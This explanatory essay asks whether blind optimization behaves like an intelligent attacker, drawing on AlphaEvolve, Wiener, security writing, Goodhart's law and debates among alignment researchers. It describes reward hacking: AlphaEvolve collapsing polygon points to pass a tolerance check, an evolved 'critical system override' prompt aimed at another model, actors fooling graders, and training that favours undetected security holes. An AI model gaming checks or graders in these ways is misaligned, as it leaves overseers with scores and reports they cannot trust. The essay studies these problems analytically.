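# Whether optimization without intent behaves like an intelligent attacker

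## Blind search, deliberate attackers and the flaws they find

Blind search is any process that produces variants and keeps those that score well, without an aim, a plan or any understanding. Biological evolution is the oldest example, and competition between firms and the training of neural networks are two others. All three turn up flaws that nobody intended or expected. An attacker wants a system to fail and reasons about how to make it fail. The results can look much alike, so people who write software, draft tax rules or train AI models have to decide how far to treat blind search like an attacker. This decision matters because guarding against a clever enemy usually takes much more effort and money than guarding against bad luck.

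A case from geometry shows how closely blind search can resemble a deliberate attacker. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind tool that evolves computer code, to look for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the team's checking program counted distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. Tao, in *math discovery at scale*, reports that AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in virtually the same place. By the triangle inequality, if four points lie within a billionth of a unit of one another, their distances from any fifth point differ by at most a billionth, and a check with a coarser tolerance counts them as equal. A polygon needs only two such clusters of four to score high, since every corner then has four "equidistant" corners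 in the opposite cluster, even though the polygon is worthless as a solution.

A rounding bug in a program written in good faith might squeeze the points together and pass the check by luck, and a contestant who had read the checking code might exploit the same flaw knowingly. AlphaEvolve reached it by selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. An evaluator runs and scores each program in a population. Some of the better programs go to a language model, which writes altered copies, and the best copies become the parents of the next generation.

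AlphaEvolve is an impure example of blind search because, although it selects blindly, its language model makes informed guesses instead of random changes. Readers of Tao's post pointed out a stranger result on the paper's last page. In a logic puzzle where the evolved code could question a weaker language model, one evolved question included a "critical system override" notice and an instruction to tell the truth. Random edits would be very unlikely to produce that question. Evolution, markets and gradient descent are closer to pure blind search.

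### Three searches with no searcher

Evolution requires that organisms differ (variation), that offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and that some types leave more offspring than others (selection). Given these, the better-reproducing type spreads whether or not anything understands why. In the simplest model, which ignores chance losses, if a variant leaves one per cent more offspring than its rival, the ratio of its numbers to its rival's grows by one per cent each generation. Starting from one individual in a thousand, it makes up half the population after about 700 generations. The process depends only on the number of surviving offspring, which combines the effects of all the organism's traits, good and bad, with its luck.

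Market selection works on firms in roughly the same way. Firms differ in their prices, products and habits. Those that make money can stay open and expand, those that lose money for long enough close, and rivals copy the survivors. The reasons behind a firm's habits don't matter. If one bakery buys cheap flour after careful study and another buys it because the owner's cousin sells it, they have the same costs and the same chance of survival. Managers do plan, but market selection is the part of the process that would continue if they didn't. It relies on profit and loss, which arrive late and reflect luck as well as skill.

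Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. A network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the network does on its training examples. At each step, the training program computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the new θ is θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. For example, if a single parameter w has loss (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6, and the next step moves it to 1.08. The loss falls from 9 to 5.76 to about 3.69.

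Nothing in that arithmetic represents the goal of reaching 3, but it uses much more information than evolution or a market does. An organism's life yields one count of offspring, while one training step on a network with a billion parameters yields a billion slopes, each giving the direction in which to change one parameter. However, the slopes are local and give no information about a much better setting that lies beyond worse ones.

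### Proxies, exploits and feedback

Each of these processes selects according to a measurable quantity, called a proxy, that stands for what people care about but may not match it. The polygon checker's score, for example, was a proxy for being a polygon with the required property. An exploit is an input, behaviour or design that scores well or gains access through a flaw the designer did not intend.

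Georgiev and colleagues encountered exploits often enough to name a "cheating phenomenon". One source of it was replacing a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, with a check at a finite set of points. A function can pass such a check and still dip below zero between the points. Google Cloud's developer guide *Reward hacking prevention* describes a simpler case, in which the objective is a score minus a weight times a penalty for broken rules. Suppose breaking a rule adds 10 to the score and 4 to the penalty. With a weight of 2, breaking the rule raises the objective by 10 − 8 = 2, so the search will settle on breaking it. The guide recommends raising the weight substantially. With a weight of 3, the same violation lowers the objective by 2.

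Feedback is the information a search gets from one try. It ranges from a pass or fail, through a numerical score, to a full gradient. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, defined feedback as "the property of being able to adjust future conduct by past performance" in the chapter *Progress and Entropy* of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). By this definition, evolution has feedback because the population's make-up adjusts, even though no single organism needs to learn anything.

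### Accident, selection and the two devils

A system faces three levels of threat: random failure, selection and a planning opponent. Random failure hits a flaw at a fixed rate, and one hit doesn't make the next more likely. Under selection, the first hit still happens by chance, but whatever made it benefits and copies of it multiply, so the flaw keeps getting hit. A planning opponent can work out where a flaw must be before anything has hit it, and can wait to exploit it until that would do the most harm.

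The glossary entry for *threat source* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers two cases: intentional exploitation of a vulnerability and situations that may trigger one by accident. A population of programs that evolves, without intent, to exploit a rounding error fits neither description well.

In *Progress and Entropy*, Wiener described science as a game against disorganization and used two devils to distinguish this opponent from a deliberate enemy. The Manichaean devil, named for a religion that saw good and evil as rival powers, is determined to win. He bluffs, hides his policy, and changes it as soon as the other side begins to work it out. The Augustinian devil, named for the theologian who held evil to be a mere absence of good, is "not a power in itself, but the measure of our own weakness". Uncovering him may take all of a scientist's resources, but he then stays uncovered because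 he does not change his methods to confuse anyone.

Wiener concluded from this that a physicist's work depends on his best moments, because nature will not exploit his mistakes, while a chess player's depends on his worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single slip. In a later chapter he rejected the idea that scientists should assume a malicious nature just to be safe, because guarding against tricks that nobody will play takes effort away from real work. That policy resembles the maximin rule of decision theory, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best.

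Wiener noticed that natural selection doesn't fit neatly under either devil. His assurance that nature never changes policy to frustrate people covered only inanimate nature. Just when medicine seems to have beaten a disease, he wrote, the germ may mutate and show traits that look like a deliberate countermove. The treatment kills the susceptible germs, and the resistant ones multiply without competition from them. A defence changes which traits selection favours, so the population shifts in response without anything noticing the defence or planning a way around it.

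AlphaEvolve's behaviour after repairs looks more Augustinian. Tao and his colleagues learned to build stricter checkers that used exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower bounds through a calculation. For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor, they counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. The search then rediscovered the optimal sofa. Once the flaw was fixed, the highest score within reach belonged to a real solution, so selection led there. The process was equally indifferent for the germ and the sofa, but the two cases differed in what was left to find after the repair.

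### Satan's computer and the security mindset

Computer security has its own version of the two devils. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts Murphy's computer, which goes wrong at random, with a network under an enemy's control, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that machines use to prove their identity to one another. Although such a protocol may have only two to five messages, a flaw in one well-known design went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen.

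The flaw that went unnoticed for seventeen years lets an attacker in the middle impersonate someone else. Alice opens a legitimate session with Charlie, who re-encrypts her greeting and sends it to Bob under her name. Bob replies with a secret number that only Alice can decrypt. Charlie cannot read the reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She takes it for Charlie's own reply, decrypts it and returns the number to him, as the protocol requires. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice. Every message is well formed, so random line noise could reproduce the attack only by generating the whole sequence by chance.

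Most real attackers are less capable than the adversary Anderson and Needham call Satan, so they set a lower standard of comparison. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders. One large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could work while the mainframe was busy overnight, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder found that he could write a stranger's account number onto his own card and withdraw the stranger's money with his own PIN. Finding the flaw took intent, but he then taught the trick to others, and the fraud spread by imitation, much as a profitable habit spreads among firms.

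In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier distinguishes reliable programs, which withstand random faults, from secure ones, which must withstand an intelligent adversary who keeps trying. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he says secure design requires a habit of looking at things and asking how someone could make them fail. His example is a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer, which would then mail out the ants. A friend marvelled that ants could be sent by post, while Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

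People disagree about whether this differs from good engineering. One commenter on *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to Schneier from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that it does not. He wrote that chance, given a few billion events, is more devious than any human adversary, and that he models failures as deliberate attacks even when no intelligence is behind them. Another commenter gave the counterexample of file formats that mark where an attachment begins and ends with a long random string. The odds of the same string appearing inside the attachment by chance are practically nil, even over billions of events. But someone who knows how the program generates its strings may be able to predict one and plant it, at odds of perhaps one in a hundred. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied Schneier's phrase to AI in the dialogue *Security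 Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017). He argues that powerful optimization calls for the same caution even where nobody means harm.

### What an attacker can do

Whether blind search has intentions depends on how intention is defined. Peter Galison, a historian of science whom Najafi interviewed in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, recalls that Wiener and his co-authors proposed in 1943 to call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By that definition, a sailor who complains that a homing torpedo is trying to get him is speaking literally. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition excludes nothing, since it would include a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Wiener and a colleague defended it by distinguishing passive objects, such as a weighted roulette wheel, from active ones, such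 as a guided missile. By that standard gradient descent is purposeful, because it corrects its course at every step, and the definition alone removes the difference between selection and attack. It is more informative to check whether blind search has each of the five abilities that matter in an attacker.

An attacker wants the failure itself, whereas selection arrives at a flaw only if exploiting it raises the score. AlphaEvolve collapsed its polygons because the collapsed ones scored well. Selection would not have favored a flaw that only crashed the checker, because it would have earned no score, though such a flaw would have appealed to a saboteur.

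A deliberate attacker can also find rare flaws, such as the predictable marker string, which random trials would not hit in the lifetime of the universe.

A deliberate attacker can use more feedback than a score. He can read manuals and error messages, and time a program's responses to infer information it doesn't output.

*Combination of steps* lets an attacker join moves that achieve nothing on their own, as Charlie did with Alice and Bob. CITP describes a slower case. Companies sent automatic emails with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, assuming that any replies would vanish harmlessly. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

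Finally, an attacker has a *defender model*, a representation of what the defender knows, checks and will do next. Wiener's Manichaean devil needs one to bluff, and a thief needs one to pick the hours when the bank's mainframe is offline. The polygon search shows no sign of one. Its trick would have been obvious to anyone who plotted the corners, which would have worried a human cheat.

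## The argument that selection is dangerous without malice

The classic statement of the claim that selection can be as dangerous as an enemy is Yudkowsky's dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amber, a philanthropist, asks Coral, a security professional, why keeping intruders out is harder than preventing crashes, since in both cases a program does something its author didn't expect. Coral answers that a system may have flaws that only a tiny share of possible inputs would trigger. Ordinary use almost never hits those inputs, because it has no connection with where they lie. A process that selects for particular outcomes can reach them, because it systematically pushes the system into unusual states. Coral concludes that designers need special caution wherever such a process is at work, whether or not anybody means harm. When Amber attributes the difficulty to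 a clever adversary, Coral corrects her: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part."

She adds that a system with no flaws would be safe from any opponent, however intelligent. She therefore advises removing doubtful assumptions before trying to outwit particular enemies. For example, a website that encrypts its password file must keep the key somewhere, so its safety depends on nobody getting both the file and the key. If it stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse, it no longer needs that assumption.

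### One kilobyte of input

Coral's example is a system that accepts one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, per session, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the system misbehave. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only 10⁻²³⁰⁰ of all inputs. A machine that had tried a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶, and its chance of having hit a bad one would be about 4 × 10⁻²²⁷⁴.

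This settles the matter for random use. The other half of the example concerns an intelligent adversary who understands the system, so he doesn't need to try inputs one after another. He might read the code, notice that it copies a name into too small a space, and send an overlong name. Blind search can't work out an attack from the code like this. The example therefore compares chance with understanding, but it doesn't cover the case in between, where a process selects without understanding.

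How easily selection finds a bad input depends on the feedback it gets. Suppose an input has 8,000 bits and is bad exactly when a particular 7,668 of them match a certain pattern. The other 332 bits are free, which gives roughly 10¹⁰⁰ bad inputs. If the only feedback is whether the system misbehaved, every input scores the same until the first success, so the search does no better than random use. If the feedback is instead the number of matching bits, the search can flip one bit at a time, keep the flips that raise the score and undo the others. It will reach a bad input within 8,001 tries (the starting input and at most one flip for each bit), which takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond at a billion tries a second. Few real systems reveal so precisely how close an input is to breaking them, but many reveal some information about it.

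### Why optimization finds extremes

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, made the general case in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). A number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003 per cent chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006 per cent matches the chance of landing more than 4 from the mean in either direction.) If you draw 1,000 numbers and keep the largest, the chance that it exceeds 4 is about 3 per cent. With 10,000 draws the chance is 27 per cent, with 100,000 it is 96 per cent, and with a million the largest is practically certain to exceed 4. Garrabrant stresses that any optimization distorts small probabilities in this way, even with no adversary behind it.

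Picking the best of n random draws can raise the chance of a rare outcome at most n-fold. For the kilobyte system, even 10²⁶ draws leave that chance negligible, so a search would have to build on partial successes. Selection also amplifies only what the score rewards. If each number had a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a hidden defect unrelated to its size, the largest number would be no more likely than any other to be defective.

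Garrabrant's other example shows how strong optimization magnifies a small mistake in the target. An optimizer draws random numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. Since 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is, the winner is more likely to lie near 1. With 10 draws, it comes from the top end about 51 per cent of the time. With 1,000 draws, that rises to about 93 per cent, and with 10,000 the chance of its coming from the bottom end is about one in a billion. If the target moves to 0.501, these figures reverse. A designer who got the target wrong by 0.002 would hardly notice under weak selection, but under strong selection he would almost always get a number from the wrong end.

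Garrabrant concludes that designers facing strong optimization need something closer to a mathematician's standard of certainty. He illustrates this with the number 82,000, which contains only 0s and 1s when written in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. When he wrote, nobody had proved whether any number above 1 does the same in bases 2 to 6. A scientist would say that none does, because the odds fall exponentially as numbers get longer and a check up to 2,000 digits had found nothing. Garrabrant would bet that the scientist is right, and he would rely on scientists against an asteroid or a plague, but with AI he would not rely on scientists alone. One reader objected that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, since such a number either exists or doesn't, and no amount of optimization can create one. The objection is fair, and it matches Coral's remark about flawless systems. Optimization can expose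 an exception that a designer thought too unlikely to matter, but only if that exception exists.

The most direct application of the argument to AI is a 2017 talk at Google by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, titled *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He compared aligning an AI, which means getting it to pursue its operators' goals, with securing software, because both must withstand intelligent searches for loopholes, including searches that chain several minor flaws together. Soares argued that a search through a very large space tends to end at extremes, because objectives often reach their highest values there, and that designers rarely picture extreme cases when they write the objective. He said explicitly that he wasn't predicting hostile machines.

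Yudkowsky's article *AI safety mindset*, on the site Arbital, explains the logic behind this. An engineer can show that a bridge can be built by finding one design that stands up, but a cryptographer can show that a cipher is secure only if every possible attack on it fails. Anyone who predicts what an optimizer will produce is in the cryptographer's position, because the prediction implies that every other possible result scores lower, and one overlooked exception makes the prediction false.

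The article's example is AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI rewarded for improving its compression of sensory data would take up science and art. Both reveal patterns, which make data easier to compress. But according to Arbital, the AI could score higher by setting up devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The data look random and hardly compress without the key, but shrink to almost nothing with it. This is a thought experiment, unlike the collapsed polygons that Tao and his colleagues got from AlphaEvolve, but in both cases the designer thought of good solutions that would score well and missed a worthless one that would score better.

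### Which premises are empirical

Garrabrant's probabilities follow from their assumptions, so no experiment could overturn them. The rest of the argument depends on facts about particular systems, including how rare the flaws are and whether ordinary use misses them. The British bank's unprotected PINs, for example, were a blunder that a curious thief could find with a card encoder. Ordinary users don't type random bits, and their habits may lead them straight to a bug or keep them away from it.

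The argument depends most on the premise that exploiting the flaw raises the score. This was true for the polygons, but not for the moving sofa once the team had repaired the checker. Even when the premise holds, the search needs enough feedback to reach the flaw from its starting point. People can measure all of this by running the search and examining the results. With an AI system, they would also have to measure whether the trained system itself keeps searching for flaws, which is what most of the replies to Yudkowsky are about.

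### No enemy in the training process

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He saw no reason to expect intuitions from computer security to predict which AI research will succeed. He argued that security work is hard because an intelligent adversary is looking for flaws, and that training usually involves no such adversary. A critic replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed, but said this supported his view because the laws that govern training are not thinking back. He granted that a misaligned AI produced by training would be an adversary, and that Coral's kind of caution would then be right.

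Pope also thinks that researchers have made great progress in stopping AI systems from gaming their instructions, and he cites the language model RoBERTa. A model fine-tuned on a few examples may learn a superficial shortcut that happens to fit all of them. With more pretraining on ordinary text, RoBERTa moved away from such shortcuts and toward the grammatical rule that the examples were meant to teach. The gaming came from too little background knowledge, whereas a determined opponent would have used more knowledge to find better tricks.

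In a later comment, Pope also objected to analogies with evolution. Engineers can compute how every parameter affects the loss, and he argues that this "white-box" access gives them far better control than a black-box search, even if they don't understand how the network works inside. That is a good reason to check results from evolution before applying them to gradient descent. However, the control is over the loss, so if the loss is a flawed proxy for what engineers want, they will optimize the flawed proxy more precisely.

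Another critic distinguished how hard a process optimizes from what its product goes on to do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) was heavily optimized to reduce its errors in predicting text, but it didn't act to make its predictions easier. If asked to choose its own training text, it would not by default have picked the most predictable text. Similarly, parts of the human brain learn by reducing prediction errors, but people don't spend all day in a dark room, where there is nothing to mispredict.

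The same critic disputed an often-cited warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell said that if an optimizer's objective leaves out something people care about, the optimizer is likely to set that thing to an extreme value. The critic replied that most parameters in neural networks stay moderate, and that in the theoretical limit of very wide networks the average parameter hardly changes during training. This is a weak rebuttal, because Russell's warning concerns conditions in the world, such as safety or fairness, rather than parameters, and billions of small parameter changes can add up to extreme behaviour. The point about GPT-3 is stronger, though it covers only systems trained to predict. A system that learns by trying actions and keeping those that earn reward has more opportunity to find flaws in its reward.

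### Not building the adversary

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepts that anyone who faces a powerful adversarial optimizer needs security, but he proposes not building one. His first choice is an AI that tries to do what people want and so never becomes an opponent. If that proves impossible, people could limit the power of AI systems or decide not to build them. He thinks making a hostile and much more capable system secure should be the last resort.

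Shah also doubts that advanced AI will seek out the extreme states that worry Garrabrant and Soares. An AI that blindly pursued one explicit goal would break common-sense rules so often that it would be useless long before it became powerful. A useful AI would probably be uncertain about its goal, and because extreme states tend to be good for only a few goals, it would have reason to avoid them. It might also pick up people's aversion to risk, and some constraints, such as that people don't want to die, are easy to learn. He hopes early failures will be small and will show designers the cases they had not foreseen.

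Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. Coral says that an AI should never run a search that will hurt people if it finds something, and Arbital notes that if everything goes right, the AI won't be an adversary, while calling that "a large 'if'". The disagreement is about how easily designers could create an adversary by accident, and how much extra work they should do to avoid relying on a guess. Coral's example is how fast an AI might improve itself. She would have the system measure its own improvement and, past a fixed amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked the result. This is safe at any speed if the mechanism works, so she doesn't need to estimate the speed. Shah replies that designs that avoid such assumptions would take a lot more time and effort, and that whether people can spare it is an empirical question.

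### Actors and graders

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, traces the danger to a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor aims only for a high score. If the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield, the actor aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader serves it as well as a plan that works. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence. He thinks the fault lies in the design and not in the difficulty of describing what people want, because the problem is just as bad for planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses as it is for human values.

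Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about what his mother would rate as hard work. When the second child notices that her fondness for the gym teacher biases her ratings, he starts spending more time near the gym teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds more such errors. The first child also gets cleverer but has no reason to look for them. Turner adds that using a grader in training is different, because rewards shape a system that may end up with goals other than reward.

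In an online exchange about this distinction, two writers imagined an AI that was trained to want diamonds but can't tell real ones from fakes that are much cheaper to make. One writer expected a capable planner to discover the fakes, since they offer by far the highest score. The other answered that making fakes requires a different process, and that an AI which had always earned its rewards with real diamonds would study geology and mining and have no reason to look for loopholes in its own idea of a diamond. The first replied that people do make such leaps. For example, someone who cares about saving lives might decide that copying minds into a computer counts, although nothing in human evolution involved computers. Neither could prove the point by argument, because it depends on how a particular system comes up with its plans.

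It matters where the plans come from. Of all possible images, the one that a face detector scores highest is probably a meaningless pattern rather than a face. But the highest-scoring of 10,000 pictures from a good face-generating program will almost certainly be a face, because the program hardly ever produces meaningless patterns. A single round of selection among sensible proposals is therefore fairly safe. AlphaEvolve's language model also made sensible proposals, but the winners of each round became the parents of the next, so the population could move far from its starting point, and it ended up at the collapsed polygons.

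Alignment schemes differ in how much of this pressure they create. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates schemes in which a second model, the helper, helps align a main model. The ratings are based on how able the main model would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. Where the main model learns by imitating an earlier model's amplified work, the paper rates its ability high but its incentive low, for a medium overall risk. Where the helper only audits the main model, the paper rates the ability low and the incentive medium. FAR AI states that these ratings are subjective, but the paper rates none of the schemes as free of risk and many as high risk.

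Some researchers expect that people can repair helpers as they go along. If the main model exploits a flaw in the helper's scoring, reviewers will notice the strange results, and their corrections will remove the flaw. After enough rounds the helper would be reliable, and starting with one that was harder to exploit would only save some rounds. This works as long as the reviewers can recognise an exploit.

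### Learning as the source of pressure

Pope's critic agreed that training has no intent to deceive, but he pointed out that it is still a search through possible programs for one that does well on a loss function and a set of examples. Whether the result is hostile depends mainly on the choice of loss function and examples, and he thinks most choices would lead to something other than what people want. So engineers should be careful from the start, when they decide what to optimize, even though there is no thinking opponent at that stage.

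The two also disagree about ice cream. Pope says people like it because eating it activates the brain's reward circuits, which makes them want more. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he grants that this may be hard. The critic replies that this assumes somebody already has the right reward. A taste for nourishing food and a taste for sugar and fat would have led our ancestors to the same meals, so their diet couldn't favour one over the other. Any set of training examples likewise fits many different rules. An engineer may know which rule he wants and still not realise which others he has failed to rule out.

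In 2023 and 2024 a defender of Yudkowsky's conclusion tried to explain where the pressure comes from without relying on a planner, a grader or vague talk of "weird" forces. He started from Coral's point that no amount of pressure can break a true assumption, so the danger arises only if an assumption is false. Training builds systems to learn what is true, so if a safety assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to pick up whatever the assumption was supposed to rule out. The designers would then be better off with a weaker learner, and he argues that this conflict is enough to make the situation adversarial, even if the system has no goals.

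His examples range from laboratory beetles to the players of a home-made fantasy game, who discover that bread, garlic and a healing potion combine into a bomb that ruins the battles their host had planned. The players bear the host no ill will, but they understand the rules and reason about them, so they are poor evidence about blind search. A better example is a model that learns to write software from reviewers who reward fast programs and penalise any security holes they spot. Suppose a clean program earns 10 points, a faster one that cuts a corner on security earns 12, and a program loses 20 points if reviewers spot a hole. A program with a kind of hole they spot 90 per cent of the time earns 12 − 18 = −6 points on average, so training removes that kind. A program with a kind they spot only 5 per cent of the time earns 12 − 1 = 11, which is more than the clean program. Training therefore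 favours the holes that reviewers miss, although neither the training process nor the model needs any notion of hiding.

A commenter objected that false assumptions can be disastrous in systems that learn nothing, such as a nuclear reactor, and that an intelligent system might discover a false assumption and do nothing about it. The defender answered that he meant assumptions about the learner itself, such as that a model trained to predict the next word won't start making long-term plans. This makes the claim narrower and more plausible. If engineers misjudge how much weight a data centre's floor can bear, it doesn't matter how quickly the model running there learns. But if they misjudge how many security holes their reviewers catch, a faster learner makes matters worse, because the reviewers' verdicts determine what it learns.

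## How selection on a proxy turns up the proxy's errors

Training that favours the security holes reviewers miss is an example of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart had made the narrower observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four types because proxies fail for several reasons.

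### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably good but probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant say this type is unavoidable, because selecting for an inexact proxy also selects for its error.

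*Extremal Goodhart* happens when selection reaches extreme states where the usual link between proxy and true value no longer holds. Sometimes the link was only an approximation. Suppose the benefit of a drug at dose d is 10d − d², and researchers have only tested doses between 0 and 1. The straight line 9d fits their data to within 0.25. A search that uses this line to pick the best dose up to 12 will pick 12, where the predicted benefit is 108 and the actual benefit is −24. In other cases, the relationship itself changes at the extreme. Wind speed varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than near the ground, so even a perfect rule for low altitudes fails higher up. *Embedded Agency* calls this type especially worrying because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

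In *causal Goodhart*, acting on the proxy changes the link between the proxy and the goal. An energy company that fills a windy valley with windmills slows the wind that made the valley attractive, and a teacher who alters grades raises them without teaching the students anything.

*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when another agent exploits the use of a proxy to pursue its own goal. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such an agent can make use of any of the other three types of failure. For instance, it might push a system into an extreme region because it knows the proxy fails there.

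The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that adversarial Goodhart is too broad, and that it is defined by who is involved while regressional and extremal Goodhart are defined by statistics. Blind search with no second agent by definition can't count as adversarial Goodhart, but it might still bring a system to the same states an attacker would. Whether strong enough selection on a proxy does this is worth testing, and the answer depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

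### True value plus error

Let V be an item's true value, X the error and U = V + X the score used for selection. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because V and X are interchangeable, each contributes half of a score t on average, so E[V given U = t] = t/2.

The best-scoring of 1,000 items scores about 4.6 on average and is worth about 2.3. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. Selecting on V directly would have found items worth about 3.2 and 4.9, so selecting on the score loses part of the possible gain to luck, but the true value still rises as the number of items grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for bell curves, which is that V's share of a high score equals its variance divided by the total variance. If the errors have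 three times the variance of V, true value rises by a quarter of a point for each point of score.

A heavy-tailed error changes this. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, which makes extreme values far more common than under the bell curve. Suppose V keeps its bell curve but X follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where values ten times further out are only about a thousand times rarer. V then averages about 1.0 among items that score 3, 0.8 among those that score 5, 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. An error above 9 occurs about once in 700 draws, while a V above 9 occurs less than once in 10¹⁸. An item with a very high score is therefore almost certainly an ordinary item with a large error.

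Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, X has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and V's tail is lighter by a large enough margin. Then, as t grows, the average V of items scoring above t falls back to the average of all items, so in the limit selection does no better than picking at random.

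How V changes as selection gets stricter depends on the tails of both V and the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a V that always lies between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, V rises to a plateau. With power-law errors, it rises and then drops sharply back to the average. If V has a heavier tail than the errors, the proxy becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy's correlation with V is 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can backfire. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

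As long as errors are independent of true value V, selecting for high scores never leaves the selected items worse on average than random ones, however heavy the tail of the error distribution. An item with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach any given score, so selection either raises the average V or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. An attacker wants items with V well below average.

### When the score rises at the value's expense

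Independence fails whenever the proxy and the things it leaves out draw on the same resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the four squared values at 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers use their sum as the proxy.

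Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no quantity can go below 0. As selection shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four quantities are at 5 and add up to 20. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, is then only 10, so selection continues until those two are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The proxy has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1, while the true total has risen from 16 to 20 and then fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

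Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every quantity missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the harm has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing quantity must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for any search method that eventually maximizes the proxy, but a search that stopped halfway through the feed example would have done some good.

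A small error in the proxy can change which policy scores highest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pursue a prize worth M or wait at a place that is useful mainly as a route to the prize. If the proxy mistakenly assigns a reward of M/20 to the waiting place and is right about everything else, the highest-scoring policy is to wait there indefinitely. Collecting the prize sends the agent on a long journey back, so the steady false reward adds up to more than the prizes would.

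An attacker wants the feed's total as low as possible, so he would set all four quantities to 0. Selection on the proxy keeps revenue and engagement high, and destroying diversity helps only if the freed resources raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that this difference affects how people can intervene. They first assumed the worst case, a machine that might wreck a quantity missing from the proxy for a negligible gain in its score. The only safe response was to switch it off at once. They then assumed a machine that wastes nothing. With such a machine, people can guarantee some improvement by rewarding whichever quantities matter most at the moment and changing the proxy before the machine has moved far. People would lose that improvement if they treated the machine as an attacker and switched it off.

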